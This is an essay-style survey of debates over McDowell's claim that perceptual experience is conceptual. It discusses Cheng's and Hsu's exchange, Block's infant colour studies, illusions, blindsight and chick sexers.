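On McDowell's view, she could not have had this very experience without this very bird, and this bird is a cardinal, so the experience does guarantee in another way that her judgement is true. But this guarantee depends on what the bird is, not on how it looks to her, so she cannot discover it by considering what she sees.

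Gersel and colleagues find a better model in McDowell's own reading of Sellars, on which a speaker defends her authority to report colours. The birdwatcher can similarly say that she knows a cardinal when she sees one. They compare her with a chicken-sexer to explain why this model, which they call the Authority Model, does not turn her knowledge into an inference. As philosophers tell the story, chicken-sexers can sort male chicks from female ones without being aware of any difference between them. A chicken-sexer who learns that she is usually right can infer from her inclination to say "male" that the chick is probably male. But she would have had the inclination even if she had known nothing about her success. The birdwatcher's skill is different, because it partly consists in knowing when to trust it. Someone just as ready to say "cardinal" at dusk, or about a red speck on the horizon,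 would lack the skill. The birdwatcher's background knowledge is part of her ability to recognise cardinals, so it need not also be a premise.

If this is how the birdwatcher knows that the bird is a cardinal, perhaps she knows that it is red in the same way. She has to see the red, but the Authority Model does not require concepts for seeing it, and a toddler might see the same red without being able to judge anything about it. McDowell writes that some concepts can be left out of experience, "but not all can". Gersel and colleagues reply that it is not obvious why not. They also do not think that their proposal falls into the Myth of the Given, since the experience justifies a belief only together with the perceiver's skill and what she knows.

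"Rational and Non-Rational Constraint on Belief" traces the problem in McDowell's revised account to his admission that a person can know something by sight even when its concept is missing from the content of her visual experience. If he had only replaced propositions with intuitions, the birdwatcher could still compare how the bird looks with how she judges it to be, and he could still argue that both must involve concepts.

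McDowell can reply that the birdwatcher can call *that* a cardinal only because a particular thing already stands out for her as something to think about, and he may say that this requires concepts. The reply is reasonable, but it is a new argument, and Peacocke or Wrathall would contest it, since both think that people can pick things out by sight before applying concepts to them. Gersel and colleagues have therefore shown that McDowell can no longer rely on the argument that made conceptualism famous, though they have not refuted conceptualism itself.

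### Cheng's proposal and Hsu's defence

In *John McDowell on Worldly Subjectivity* (2021), Tony Cheng proposes that McDowell give up conceptualism. Cheng agrees with him that the "bare presence" of something cannot justify a belief, but sees no reason why only conceptual things should have structure. He thinks McDowell needs only that experience have a structure that lets the perceiver bring it under concepts afterwards. He finds this idea in McDowell's own claim that each aspect of an intuition is "in a form in which it is already suitable" for use in judgement, even if nobody has used it yet. In psychological experiments, people often cannot report most of what they seem to have seen. Cheng thinks they experience these things non-conceptually, and that attention then carves some of them out.

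Hsu (2024), in *The significance of conceptualism in McDowell*, replies that structure alone cannot explain how experience gives us reasons, since the early stages of visual processing in the brain are structured but don't give anyone reasons. Structure also fails to explain how attention selects one feature over another. As for the experiments, a conceptualist need not think that people can report everything they experience. Just as a person could think many things she is not thinking now, she may be able to access only part of an experience even if all of it is conceptual.

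Hsu is right that structure alone is not enough, but Cheng asks for *suitable* structure, and Peacocke proposes what makes it suitable when he links a tile's visible symmetries to the concept SQUARE. Hsu suspects that such ways of looking are demonstrative concepts, like "that shade", or else that we borrow the idea of their being correct from talk of true judgements.

Hsu's main argument, which comes from Sellars, is that non-conceptual content cannot justify a belief because it lacks propositional form, which anything that justifies a belief must have. If this is right, non-conceptualists have the burden of proof. But intuitional content does not have propositional form either, so the argument would also rule out the account Hsu is defending.

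### What "conceptual" means

In a 2006 paper, "Conceptual Capacities in Perception", McDowell stipulates that he uses "conceptual" for capacities that "belong essentially to their possessor's rationality". By rationality he means responsiveness to reasons as reasons, which includes being able to step back and consider them. He admits that other people use the word differently, for other purposes.

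Cheng objects that McDowell cannot win the argument by defining concepts as whatever belongs to reason. McDowell holds that the space of reasons and the space of concepts are the same, and this definition would make his thesis trivial and his dispute with the non-conceptualists senseless. Cheng also regrets that the definition cuts philosophy off from what psychologists say about concepts. He lets McDowell stipulate that whatever is conceptual belongs to rationality, but not that rationality always requires concepts.

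Hsu answers by separating what McDowell means by "conceptual" from whether his thesis is true. On Hsu's formula, something is conceptual if and only if people can use it in active thinking that is open to reflection on its own credentials. It follows that whatever is conceptual belongs to rationality. Hsu compares this to the truth that a triangle has as many angles as sides, which people can know without observation but only with some thought, rather than to the empty truth that vixens are female foxes.

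On this definition, conceptual content is content that a person can use in reflective thinking, so non-conceptual content is content she cannot use in that way. If a reason must also be something she can reflect on, then non-conceptual content cannot give her a reason. This further premise is not true by definition, and Brandom rejects it. But many of McDowell's opponents accept something like it, at least for the sake of argument, and for them the conclusion is not worth disputing.

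The conclusion is also no longer the one that Peacocke and Byrne deny. The look of a square tile may pass Byrne's test for non-conceptual content even though the woman who sees it can think about how it looks and ask whether that is a reason to call it square. The look would then be non-conceptual in Byrne's sense but conceptual in Hsu's. Hsu writes that anyone who thinks the content of experience must be usable in reflective thinking is "in effect committed to conceptualism". That would seem to make almost everyone who thinks that experience gives people reasons a conceptualist.

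Hsu argues that the dispute is not merely verbal, because experience can take only certain forms if people are to use it in thought. But experience may meet this requirement without drawing on concepts. The mental maps that Heck describes can guide what people think and say about a city, and he does not believe they are made of concepts.

McDowell's definition cannot settle when a person's rational capacities start to operate. Everyone agrees that the woman uses them when she judges that the tile is square. McDowell thinks they are already operating when the tile looks square to her, and Byrne thinks McDowell has given no good reason to believe this. McDowell allows, with his example of the fleeing animal, that a creature without concepts can perceive reasons in a loose sense. But his claim is about the demanding sense, and he still has to show that the perceiving itself, and not only what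 people do with it, requires concepts.

*McDowell and the Contents of Intuition* (Browning 2019) argues that it is indeterminate what McDowell now means, if anything, when he calls intuitional content conceptual. As a result, it argues, he switches between two notions of intuitional content, which give incompatible accounts of how a perceiver gets from experience to judgement. The passages that Cheng and Hsu argue about do support two readings. If the concept RED is already at work when the birdwatcher sees the bird, then her judgement makes explicit what was already there. If she has to carve the angle of the crest out of what she sees before she has any concept of it, then she seems to acquire the concept only by carving it out, as Cheng says. McDowell can insist that the angle was conceptual all along because she *could* carve it out, but this is very close to Wright's idea of an experience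 that is merely fit for concepts.

### Whether the basic concepts can change

In *Mind and World*, McDowell also requires people to have a "standing willingness to refashion concepts". *Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given*, a 2024 article, turns this requirement against him. The birdwatcher and her friend are supposed to share an experience of colours and shapes, whatever else they know. The article takes this to mean that the basic content of experience is the same for everyone at all times. But if people cannot change this content, it is not conceptual.

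To support the idea that basic experience stays the same, the article gives the example of a child who calls a dolphin a fish. She later learns to *say* that it is a mammal, but it still looks like a fish to her. The article favors a view it attributes to Kant, in which perception sorts things by their visible form without using concepts. This sorting doesn't commit anyone to a belief. People take responsibility for it only when they treat it as a hypothesis and test whether things that look alike have anything else in common.

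The dolphin example is not a problem for McDowell, since FISH and MAMMAL are among the concepts he has taken out of experience. The birdwatcher example requires only that two people with the same concepts of colour and shape can see a bird alike, so it does not show that basic experience can never change. McDowell could say that a society with other basic concepts, such as Churchland's people who feel caloric pressure, would have other experiences. The article considers this reply and objects that children must be able to see some things as alike before they can learn any language. That is plausible, and McDowell has never denied that infants perceive things in some way. But he would have to say that learning a language replaces this way of seeing, whereas the article holds that adults keep it.

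In a reply to Cheng, *Separating McDowell's Two Myths of the Given*, Gersel (2024) suggests another way out. He thinks McDowell treats two different mistakes as one Myth of the Given, and that after his revisions McDowell has grounds for objecting to only one of them. McDowell could then keep a version of the idea that the space of reasons is conceptual while agreeing with Travis that experience has no content at all. Gersel also considers objections McDowell might raise against Travis. He is not convinced by them, but he points out that if they are sound, they count equally against Cheng's non-conceptual content. So McDowell should either remain a conceptualist or join Travis.

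If McDowell adopted Travis's view, the bird would still constrain what the birdwatcher ought to think, because it would be in plain view and she could recognise it. But her experience would have no content, conceptual or not, that could constrain her thinking. McDowell would also have to describe illusions differently. According to Travis, the Müller-Lyer lines merely share a look with lines that really are unequal, and the experience does not represent the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal.

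## Four test cases and what each view says about them

Travis and the philosophers who think experience has content disagree about what the Müller-Lyer illusion shows. Philosophers often bring three other cases into this dispute: perceivers who lack concepts, patients who respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, and workers who can tell things apart without knowing how. Each of the four cases challenges a different step in the arguments.

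### Illusions that fool nobody

A woman who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines should believe that they are equal, though one still looks longer. Its appearance may still give her a reason to believe it is longer, but one that the measurement outweighs, or it may give her no reason at all, depending on what else she knows.

Suppose that she has never heard of the illusion and that she used a cheap ruler. If she later learns that the ruler was bent, she should go back to thinking that one line is longer. The way the lines looked was still a reason for that belief after she measured them, but the measurement outweighed it. Now suppose she knows that arrowheads like these make equal lines look unequal. She should not return to her old belief when she learns about the ruler, because the lines would look this way even if they were equal. Epistemologists say that her knowledge *undercuts* the reason,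 meaning that the lines still look unequal to her but this no longer supports believing that they are.

Illusions are awkward for the idea that motivation supports belief. In a note on them, Wrathall quotes Merleau-Ponty's remark that the whole pattern of lines in Zöllner's figure "motivates the false judgement". The pattern presumably gives people the same motive whether or not they know about the illusion, but only those who don't know about it have any reason to believe what they seem to see. Wrathall therefore needs a further condition, as he did in the case of the neighbour's eyebrows. Antich could supply one by saying that covering the arrowheads gives a better view of the lines, so the norms of perception favour how the lines look then.

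Someone who has seen the moon illusion for fifty years may not be at all tempted to believe that the moon shrinks as it rises, but it still looks huge at the horizon. If so, how things look is not the same as what a person feels inclined to believe. That is a problem for Davidson, who holds that sensations have no content. He can explain the newcomer, who forms a false belief because of the lines, and the person who feels drawn to that belief but resists it. He has less to say about someone who feels no temptation but to whom the moon still looks huge.

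The other views do fairly well here. Peacocke's perceiver is entitled to take her experience at face value only if she has no reason to distrust it, and knowing about the illusion gives her one. Burge has a similar condition, and McDowell's perceiver can step back from what she seems to see. None of these answers depends on whether the look is conceptual. McDowell does have trouble with the newcomer, because he thinks seeing gives a person her reason by putting her in touch with how things are, and the newcomer's experience does not do this. He can excuse her only in the way he would excuse the hypnotised man.

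### McDowell on infants and other animals

Since McDowell ties concepts to learning a language, he has to say that infants and other animals lack the kind of experience that adults have. In *Mind and World* he denies that this makes them machines. He grants that they are perceptually sensitive to their surroundings, and says that people have the same sensitivity in a special form. He rejects the natural view that an adult's experience is what an infant has plus some concepts, because what the infant has would then be the Given.

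Wright points out that, on McDowell's view, a cat cannot have a person's experience of a tree minus the concepts. That may be tolerable, because the cat still shows that it is sensitive to the tree by climbing it. But Wright thinks that the same reasoning about pain "does great violence" to the ordinary view that a creature can be in pain without the concept of pain. McDowell cannot say that the cat is in pain but does not consciously feel it, because a pain that is not in consciousness does not seem to be a pain at all.

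According to Wright, McDowell has long known about the problem and thinks it calls for "keeping one's head" rather than giving up the view. McDowell draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's distinction between living in an environment and having a world. An animal's biological needs set the problems and opportunities that its environment presents. People can also stand back from their needs and consider how things are. An adult with toothache, unlike a cat, can wonder whether it is worse than yesterday and whether to see a dentist.

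This describes a real difference in what adults can do about their pain, but it does not show that the hurting is different. A toddler who learns to say "it hurts" does not seem to start feeling something new. McDowell's best defence is that two things can be of one kind without sharing a part. Red and blue are both colours, but nobody can make red by taking plain colour and adding something to it. Likewise, a cat and an adult could both be in pain without their pains having a common ingredient. This makes his position coherent, but it gives no reason to prefer that position to Wright's proposal, which avoids the problem.

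### Colours without colour concepts

Ned Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues from experiments on infants that perception is non-conceptual. He uses "concept" to mean a representation that functions in thought and reasoning. He thinks infants sort colours into categories for months before they normally use any concept of colour.

The evidence about sorting comes mostly from how long babies look at things. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, tested 179 babies aged four to six months (Science News, *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*). Each baby saw two squares of the same colour until it was familiar, and then one square changed to a new hue. Babies tend to look longer at what is new to them, so a baby who does not look longer is treating the two hues alike. The experimenters used 14 hues and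 13 pairs, with separate groups of babies for different pairs (*Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, a later analysis of the same data). The babies divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which largely matched common divisions in a survey of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies.

Other methods give similar results. Anna Franklin and colleagues found in 2005 that four-month-olds moved their eyes to a coloured patch faster when it was blue on a green background than when the patch and background were shades of the same category, although the experimenters had tried to make the colour differences equal. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, measured blood oxygen in the brains of infants aged five to seven months. The response was stronger when the display alternated between green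 and blue than between two greens.

Block then turns to experiments in which infants might be expected to use colour but don't. Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object passing behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects. When a box went behind the screen and a ball came out, infants of four and a half months looked longer, as if surprised. When a red ball went behind it and a green ball came out, infants did not look longer until they were eleven and a half months old. In an experiment by Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall (2000), twelve-month-olds watched two objects come out from behind a screen in turn and go back. When the experimenters lifted the screen, the infants looked longer if one of the objects now had the wrong shape, but not if it had the wrong colour. They had to remember the first object for about four seconds while they watched the second. Block thinks this requires working memory,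 which people use for reasoning, and not just a lingering visual image.

Block concludes that infants between about six and eleven months see colours, and see them as falling into categories, without normally using colour concepts. He does not say that they *cannot* use such concepts. Wilcox also showed infants a red cup pouring salt and a green cup pounding a peg. After three rounds of this, infants of seven and a half months did look longer when the red ball came out green. Block argues that if seeing colour involved colour concepts, infants would not need training to use them. He adds that colour words are strangely hard to learn. Most of the two- and three-year-olds whom Mabel Rice taught in 1980 needed more than a thousand trials to master "red" and "green".

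*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* criticises both halves of Block's argument. The looking-time results depend on the infant's memory of the earlier colour, so the categories may belong to memory rather than to vision. The eye-movement results avoid this problem, but they may show only that vision is biased towards certain typical shades. If vision makes a greenish blue look slightly more like typical blue, and a bluish green slightly more like typical green, the two will stand out against each other more than they would without the bias. This could happen even if the visual system does not represent blue as such.

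The critic's point about surprise is more damaging. An infant who does not look longer may have noticed the change and not cared, perhaps because colours often seem to change with the light. Kaldy and Blaser tested this in 2009 with nine-month-olds. They first used the infants' initial glances to find a colour difference and a shape difference that were equally eye-catching. Then they hid an object behind a screen for two seconds and revealed it with a new colour or a new shape. The infants looked longer in both cases, without any training. Their surprise lasted three trials for new colours but only one for new shapes.

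This result seriously weakens Block's claim about infants between nine and eleven months. It leaves a gap between four months, when infants already respond differently to blue and green, and nine months. But the same experiment on younger infants may close that gap, which is a risk for any argument that depends on what infants have not yet done in a laboratory.

Experiments with monkeys also suggest caution about the categories. In *The origin of color categories* (2024), Garside, Chang and colleagues showed four macaques a colour and, less than a second later, had them pick the same colour out of four. Over 209,456 trials, the monkeys' mistakes seemed to cluster around a peach colour and a teal one, as if these were the centres of categories. But a model with no shared categories, in which the colours were closer together in some regions than in others, explained the mistakes better. Only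 one monkey seemed to have a category, which the others did not share. Garside and colleagues conclude that shared colour categories require something like language, and they point out that the infants in the human studies had already spent months among people who talk about colours. Still, the monkeys matched colours well, so seeing colours does not seem to depend on sorting them as people do.

### What the infant studies can and cannot settle

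A one-year-old who is surprised by a green ball lacks concepts in McDowell's sense because she cannot yet respond to reasons *as* reasons. Experiments on exactly when infants begin to use colour concepts therefore matter little to his view.

One might also argue on McDowell's behalf that infants are not conscious of colours, and so do not really perceive them. Block answers that infants act as if they are conscious of them. They prefer some colours to others by three months, they get bored with a colour and look away, and at six months they would rather look at a normal face than a blue one. Boredom and interest are states of the whole infant, not just of some process in her brain.

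Block's evidence about adults bears on McDowell's view more directly. A man who had been an expert on car paint for an insurance company suffered a stroke in the left side of his brain. He could still give the usual colour of 16 out of 20 familiar things, such as that flamingos are pink, but he had great difficulty naming the colours in front of him. The researchers showed him pairs of circles, each with one colour on top and another below, and asked which circle's two colours belonged to the same category. He did this about as well as the weaker normal subjects, and whether he could name a colour did not predict whether he could sort it. Block infers that adults do not sort colours by means of the concepts they use to name them.

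McDowell can reply that the man still had concepts like *that colour*. When the man saw a red sample, he sometimes worked out its name by reasoning that it was the colour of blood, so it must be red. He could evidently think about the colour he saw. But this fits Peacocke's view at least as well, because the look of the sample gave the man something to reason from before he could apply the concept RED to it.

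Experiments like these can show that a perceptual state occurs in a creature that lacks a certain concept or is not using it, but they cannot show that the state is a *reason* for belief. Looking times show what an infant distinguishes and expects, not what she ought to believe. And if a creature cannot judge that something is red, its experience has no such judgement to support, as Byrne said of the toddler who sees a square.

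Block himself does not think that perceptions are reasons. He takes reasons to be representations that can serve as premises, and perceptions to be only a basis for forming them. If the infants later acquired colour concepts, their perceptions would put them in a position to think about colours, much as Wright proposed. So although Block firmly defends non-conceptual perception, he agrees with McDowell and disagrees with Peacocke about what it can do for belief.

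### Guessing right without seeing

The patients Ayers mentions against Davidson, who can report flashes they do not consciously see, have blindsight. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a well-known patient, D.B., in 1974. Surgeons had removed part of the visual cortex on the right side of his brain, and he reported seeing nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. The researchers presented lights there and asked him to point to where they had appeared. They also asked him to guess whether a line was vertical or horizontal, and whether a figure was an X or an O. When the figures were large enough, he was nearly always right, while someone guessing at random would be right half the time. He was astonished to hear this and insisted that he had only been guessing.

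D.B. had the concepts of an X and an O, and the figure reliably caused him to give the right answer. But he seems to have had no reason to think that the figure was an X, at least until someone told him his score. So the world does not give someone a reason just by reliably producing the right response in them, even if they have the right concept.

This does not refute views on which a reliable cause can warrant a belief, because D.B. did not *believe* that there was an X. Philosophers therefore imagine a patient who no longer has to guess. Thoughts such as "there is an X on the left" simply come to her, they are nearly always true, and she believes them. A simple reliabilist has to say that her beliefs are as well warranted as those of someone who sees the X. Brandom, for whom observation does not require conscious experience, can say much the same. Burge's conditions don't include consciousness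 either, although a damaged visual system may not meet his condition that the system work properly.

Most people will feel that a person who sees the X has something this patient lacks, but Davidson cannot call it a reason. On his view, neither has a reason until she has a belief, and then each can appeal to her other beliefs, including beliefs about her own reliability. The patient must appeal to her record if asked why she believes there is an X. The person who sees it can say what it looks like. She can also look more closely, notice that one stroke is longer, and give up her belief if the figure turns out to be a Y. Peacocke and McDowell can both explain this difference, since each thinks that conscious experience gives the perceiver her reason.

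But the difference may come from how much information the two people have. We could imagine a patient whose unconscious vision gave her thoughts about every stroke, in whatever detail she wanted, so that she could answer all the same questions. If she would still lack a reason, it must be because nothing looks any way to her, and no experiment on D.B. shows whether she would lack one. Many actual blindsight patients also have a vague feeling that something happened, and the philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that they have poor conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. If he is right, blindsight is not a case of perception without experience, and only the imaginary patient can test these views.

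### Chick sexers

Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch. In Brandom's version of the philosophers' story, the sorters believe they see the difference but actually smell it. Such people would be a counterexample to the claim that anyone who knows something must be able to give a reason for it.

The real sorters gently squeeze the chick and look at a small area under its tail. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, a 1987 study by the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar, reports that experts sorted about a thousand chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy, and usually needed years of practice to do so. Beginners who judged 18 photographs at first did only slightly better than chance. They then learned where to look, and to check whether a small structure there bulged outwards or was flat or hollow. Their scores rose to about the level of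 a group of experts who judged the same photographs. The correlation between which pictures beginners and experts found easy or hard also rose, from 0.21 to 0.82.

This was a small test with pictures, and live chicks are harder to judge, but it strongly suggests that the experts respond to a visible difference that a person can state in a sentence. An expert who could not have stated it might still have said "it looks like a male" and pointed to the place. The woman says about as much when she explains that the tile looks square. Since McDowell requires only a minimal statement, the real sorters are not a counterexample. They are more like the painters who knew that a face looked alive before anyone had noticed the gleam in its eye.

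The imaginary sorter, who is aware of no difference between the chicks, is in the same position as the blindsight patient whose thoughts simply come to her. Brandom and McDowell would disagree about whether the sorter knows which chicks are male, though her sorting would be useful to a hatchery whether or not she does.
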